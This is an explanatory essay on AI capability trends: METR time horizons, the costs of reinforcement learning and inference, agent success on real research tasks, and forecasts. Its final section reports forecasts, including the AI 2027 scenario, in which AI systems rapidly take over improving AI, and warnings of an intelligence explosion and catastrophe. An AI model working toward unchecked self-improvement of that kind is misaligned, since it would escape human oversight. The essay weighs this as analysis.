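The timing of the growth in horizons is consistent with reasoning training having contributed to it. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in late 2024, and Lee gives o1 a horizon of 40 minutes, ten times that of GPT-4. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use.

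The kinds of task that improved faster are also consistent with reinforcement learning having driven the gains. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of AI capabilities, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Progress did not speed up in the same way on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems whose format has not been a focus of recent reinforcement learning. However, only about a year of WeirdML results predates the reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

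This evidence supports training with verifiable rewards in general, but it does not separate the effects of reasoning training from those of agentic RL, which uses the same kind of reward and became common at about the same time.

The amount left to explain is also smaller than the table suggests. If the 196-day pace had continued from GPT-4, the horizon would have reached about 1.9 hours by the release of Opus 4.5. METR measured 5.3 hours. Of the 6.5 doublings in between, the long-run pace accounts for five, leaving one and a half for anything new. (The 196-day figure includes the recent fast years, so the true earlier pace was slower and the excess somewhat larger.)

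Marcus argues that much of the recent advance comes from code interpreters, verification tools and harnesses. Harnesses did need some attention when reasoning models first appeared. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR slightly modified its harness for o1-preview and o1. But METR's own comparison suggests that harnesses explain little of its trend. It ran five models on the same tasks in two different systems, and these were the estimated horizons:

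| Model | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

The largest change was about a third, far smaller than the 90-fold growth between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. But both systems were built for evaluation, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the elaborate harnesses in commercial coding products.

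Frontier models also rank somewhat differently in mathematics and software engineering. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee splits Epoch's index of AI capabilities by subject. Astra has a record score of 170 in mathematics but scores 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. If reasoning gains transferred fully, the best model at mathematics should usually lead in both. However, the gap is small, and the companies' models differ in many other ways.

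Since late 2025, AI has also been speeding up the research behind new models. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that scores on the company's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though it considers that figure very uncertain. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which greater spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the speed-up.

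Reasoning training probably contributed to the faster trend, since it came first and improved the skills that METR identified. But the record can't show how much it contributed, and agentic RL and AI-assisted research account for at least some of the later part of the trend.

### The price of further gains

More computation when the model runs is harder to treat as a rival explanation, because reasoning training makes that computation useful. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord separates two effects of this training, which improves a model's answers at a given length and also enables it to use much longer ones. In the early example he examines, the model could use about 30 times as many tokens, and the extra length contributed more to its performance than the improvement at a given length did.

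Ord then estimates how much each kind of computation buys. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of scores on the AIME mathematics exam, one against computation for reinforcement learning and the other against computation for answering. Both appear to cover a 100-fold increase:

1. With 100 times the computation for answering, the score rises from about 20% to 80%.
2. With 100 times the reinforcement learning, it rises only from about 33% to 66%.
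3. The second line is therefore about half as steep, so reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain.
4. Raising the score from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take 100 × 100, or 10,000 times the computation.

A later chart for o3 shows a similar slope, with a 10,000-fold increase raising the score from about 26% to 88%. Ord links the poor return to how little information each attempt provides, which was the subject of his earlier essay.

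Reinforcement learning was cheap to scale up at first because so little was being spent on it. If a tenfold increase takes its cost from 1% to 10% of the cost of pre-training, the total training bill rises by only about a tenth. Once the two costs are equal, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. xAI indicated in July 2025 that the two costs were equal for Grok 4. In October 2025, Ord predicted that there might be one more jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, and that reinforcement learning would then no longer be cheap to scale up.

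In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI agrees that models need long outputs to get much of the gain from reinforcement learning. It doubts the 10,000-fold figure, however, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the computation axes of its o1 charts and Ord estimated the slopes from few data points. Better algorithms could also make the slope steeper. In one study of smaller training runs, an improved method gained more than twice as much as GRPO for the same increase in computation. Epoch also expects that better and more varied tasks have helped since o1 and o3.

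Epoch also argues that the cost of running models falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

Progress on METR's tasks has not visibly slowed since Ord's prediction. This doesn't refute his estimate, because the gains could have come from better environments, better base models or longer outputs. His training curves come from a mathematics exam. Returns on long agent tasks could be worse, because an agent's attempts take more compute, or better, because developers had done much less of this kind of training when he wrote.

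METR has tried to measure the cost of agents' work directly with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric*). METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. People need about 16 hours of work, costing about $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, and they spend most of that time on ideas that fail.

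Six models each had up to $10,000 to improve an already highly tuned version. GPT-5.5 improved it by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. The models' expenditure horizons, the budgets above which people were still the better value, ranged from zero to $3,300.

### Research work inside AI companies

OpenAI has published success rates for the work its researchers actually give to agents. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports the share of tasks that agents completed without human help, shown in the first two rows below. The last two rows are rough estimates from fitting METR's type of curve to those figures:

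| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled in about five months, not much slower than METR's trend, but the 80% horizon hardly changed. Two data points per month are not much to fit a curve to, and the 80% values are especially uncertain because they lie well below the job lengths measured. Still, agents seem to have become able to do many more long jobs without becoming dependable at short ones.

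Task length alone doesn't explain the failures. Under Ord's half-life rule, a 46% success rate should fall to about 21% when tasks become twice as long, but it fell only to 35%. The type of work mattered more. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing software to run and serve models. Agentic RL depends on environments for training and evaluation, and agents succeeded at only 29% of tasks that involved building them, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

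Naam draws a harsher conclusion from OpenAI's data and similar data from Google. He puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and at 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart and a general index of capability are 33 and 41 times as long. Forecasters had expected them to be up to ten times as long, because METR times people who are new to a task, while company staff know their own work. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies.

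The comparison may understate the models' progress. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed the mix as models improved. If they now delegate harder tasks of the same length, the success rate will have risen less than the models' ability. Naam's choice of an 80% threshold also matters, because the implied 50% horizon rose much faster. Still, real work is the more relevant test of whether skills transfer, and there the models are much further behind than METR's chart suggests.

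Agents also score low on other tests of realistic work. SemiAnalysis built GDPx, a set of tasks in 11 fields with a time limit of eight hours per task. In the finance tasks, an agent has to find information among thousands of files. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks, and that every model scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered some scores. When SemiAnalysis excluded the three fields where the filters intervened, GPT-6 Astra moved from third place to first.

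Agents do worst where success depends on judgement. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations. Its own researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Kirgis and colleagues found a similar split in July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Their agents did all the engineering for two research projects based on unpublished papers, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Carrying out a long technical job seems to be a separate skill from deciding what would make it worth doing, and verifiable rewards mainly train the first.

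### Forecasts and how they have fared

Many people who expect the fastest progress are alarmed by it. Daniel Kokotajlo was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems rapidly take over improving AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as saying in November 2026 that this "intelligence explosion" will happen in 2027 after all. Ajeya Cotra of METR says that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but she also calls for far more and better evidence. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance of a catastrophe within six months.

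They argue mainly that if models already speed up AI research, better models will speed it up further, so extrapolating the present trend could underestimate future progress. METR's Anthropic study is the main new evidence for this. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's estimate.

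Before the study came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports that METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement. The estimate of 1.9 could therefore be accurate for easily verified tasks but too high for research as a whole.

The original *AI 2027* scenario predicted faster progress than even benchmarks show. According to Naam, it had agents completing software tasks that take people months by late 2026, while the latest METR results show agents completing tasks that take people about a week. If that length doubles every 3.6 months, agents would reach month-long tasks in roughly seven months, so the scenario would be right about the direction of progress but too early.

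The sceptics' more specific claims have mostly held up better than their general dismissals. Marcus argued in May that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the methods behind recent gains probably work best in areas like coding. OpenAI's success rates and METR's judgement tasks both support him. Witkin's view that we can learn almost nothing from METR's chart is harder to defend, because success on OpenAI's longer research tasks has also risen quickly.

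The two sides disagree most about how far research depends on judgement. Agents could speed research up a great deal if most of the work consists of experiments that a program can check, with people supplying the ideas. But if progress is limited mainly by a shortage of good ideas, faster experiments will soon stop helping. METR saw no major bottleneck that would halt progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but has little confidence in that finding. OpenAI researchers credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. One pre-training researcher told the company that he is still better than the models at judging which ideas deserve attention, but isn't at all sure this will last.
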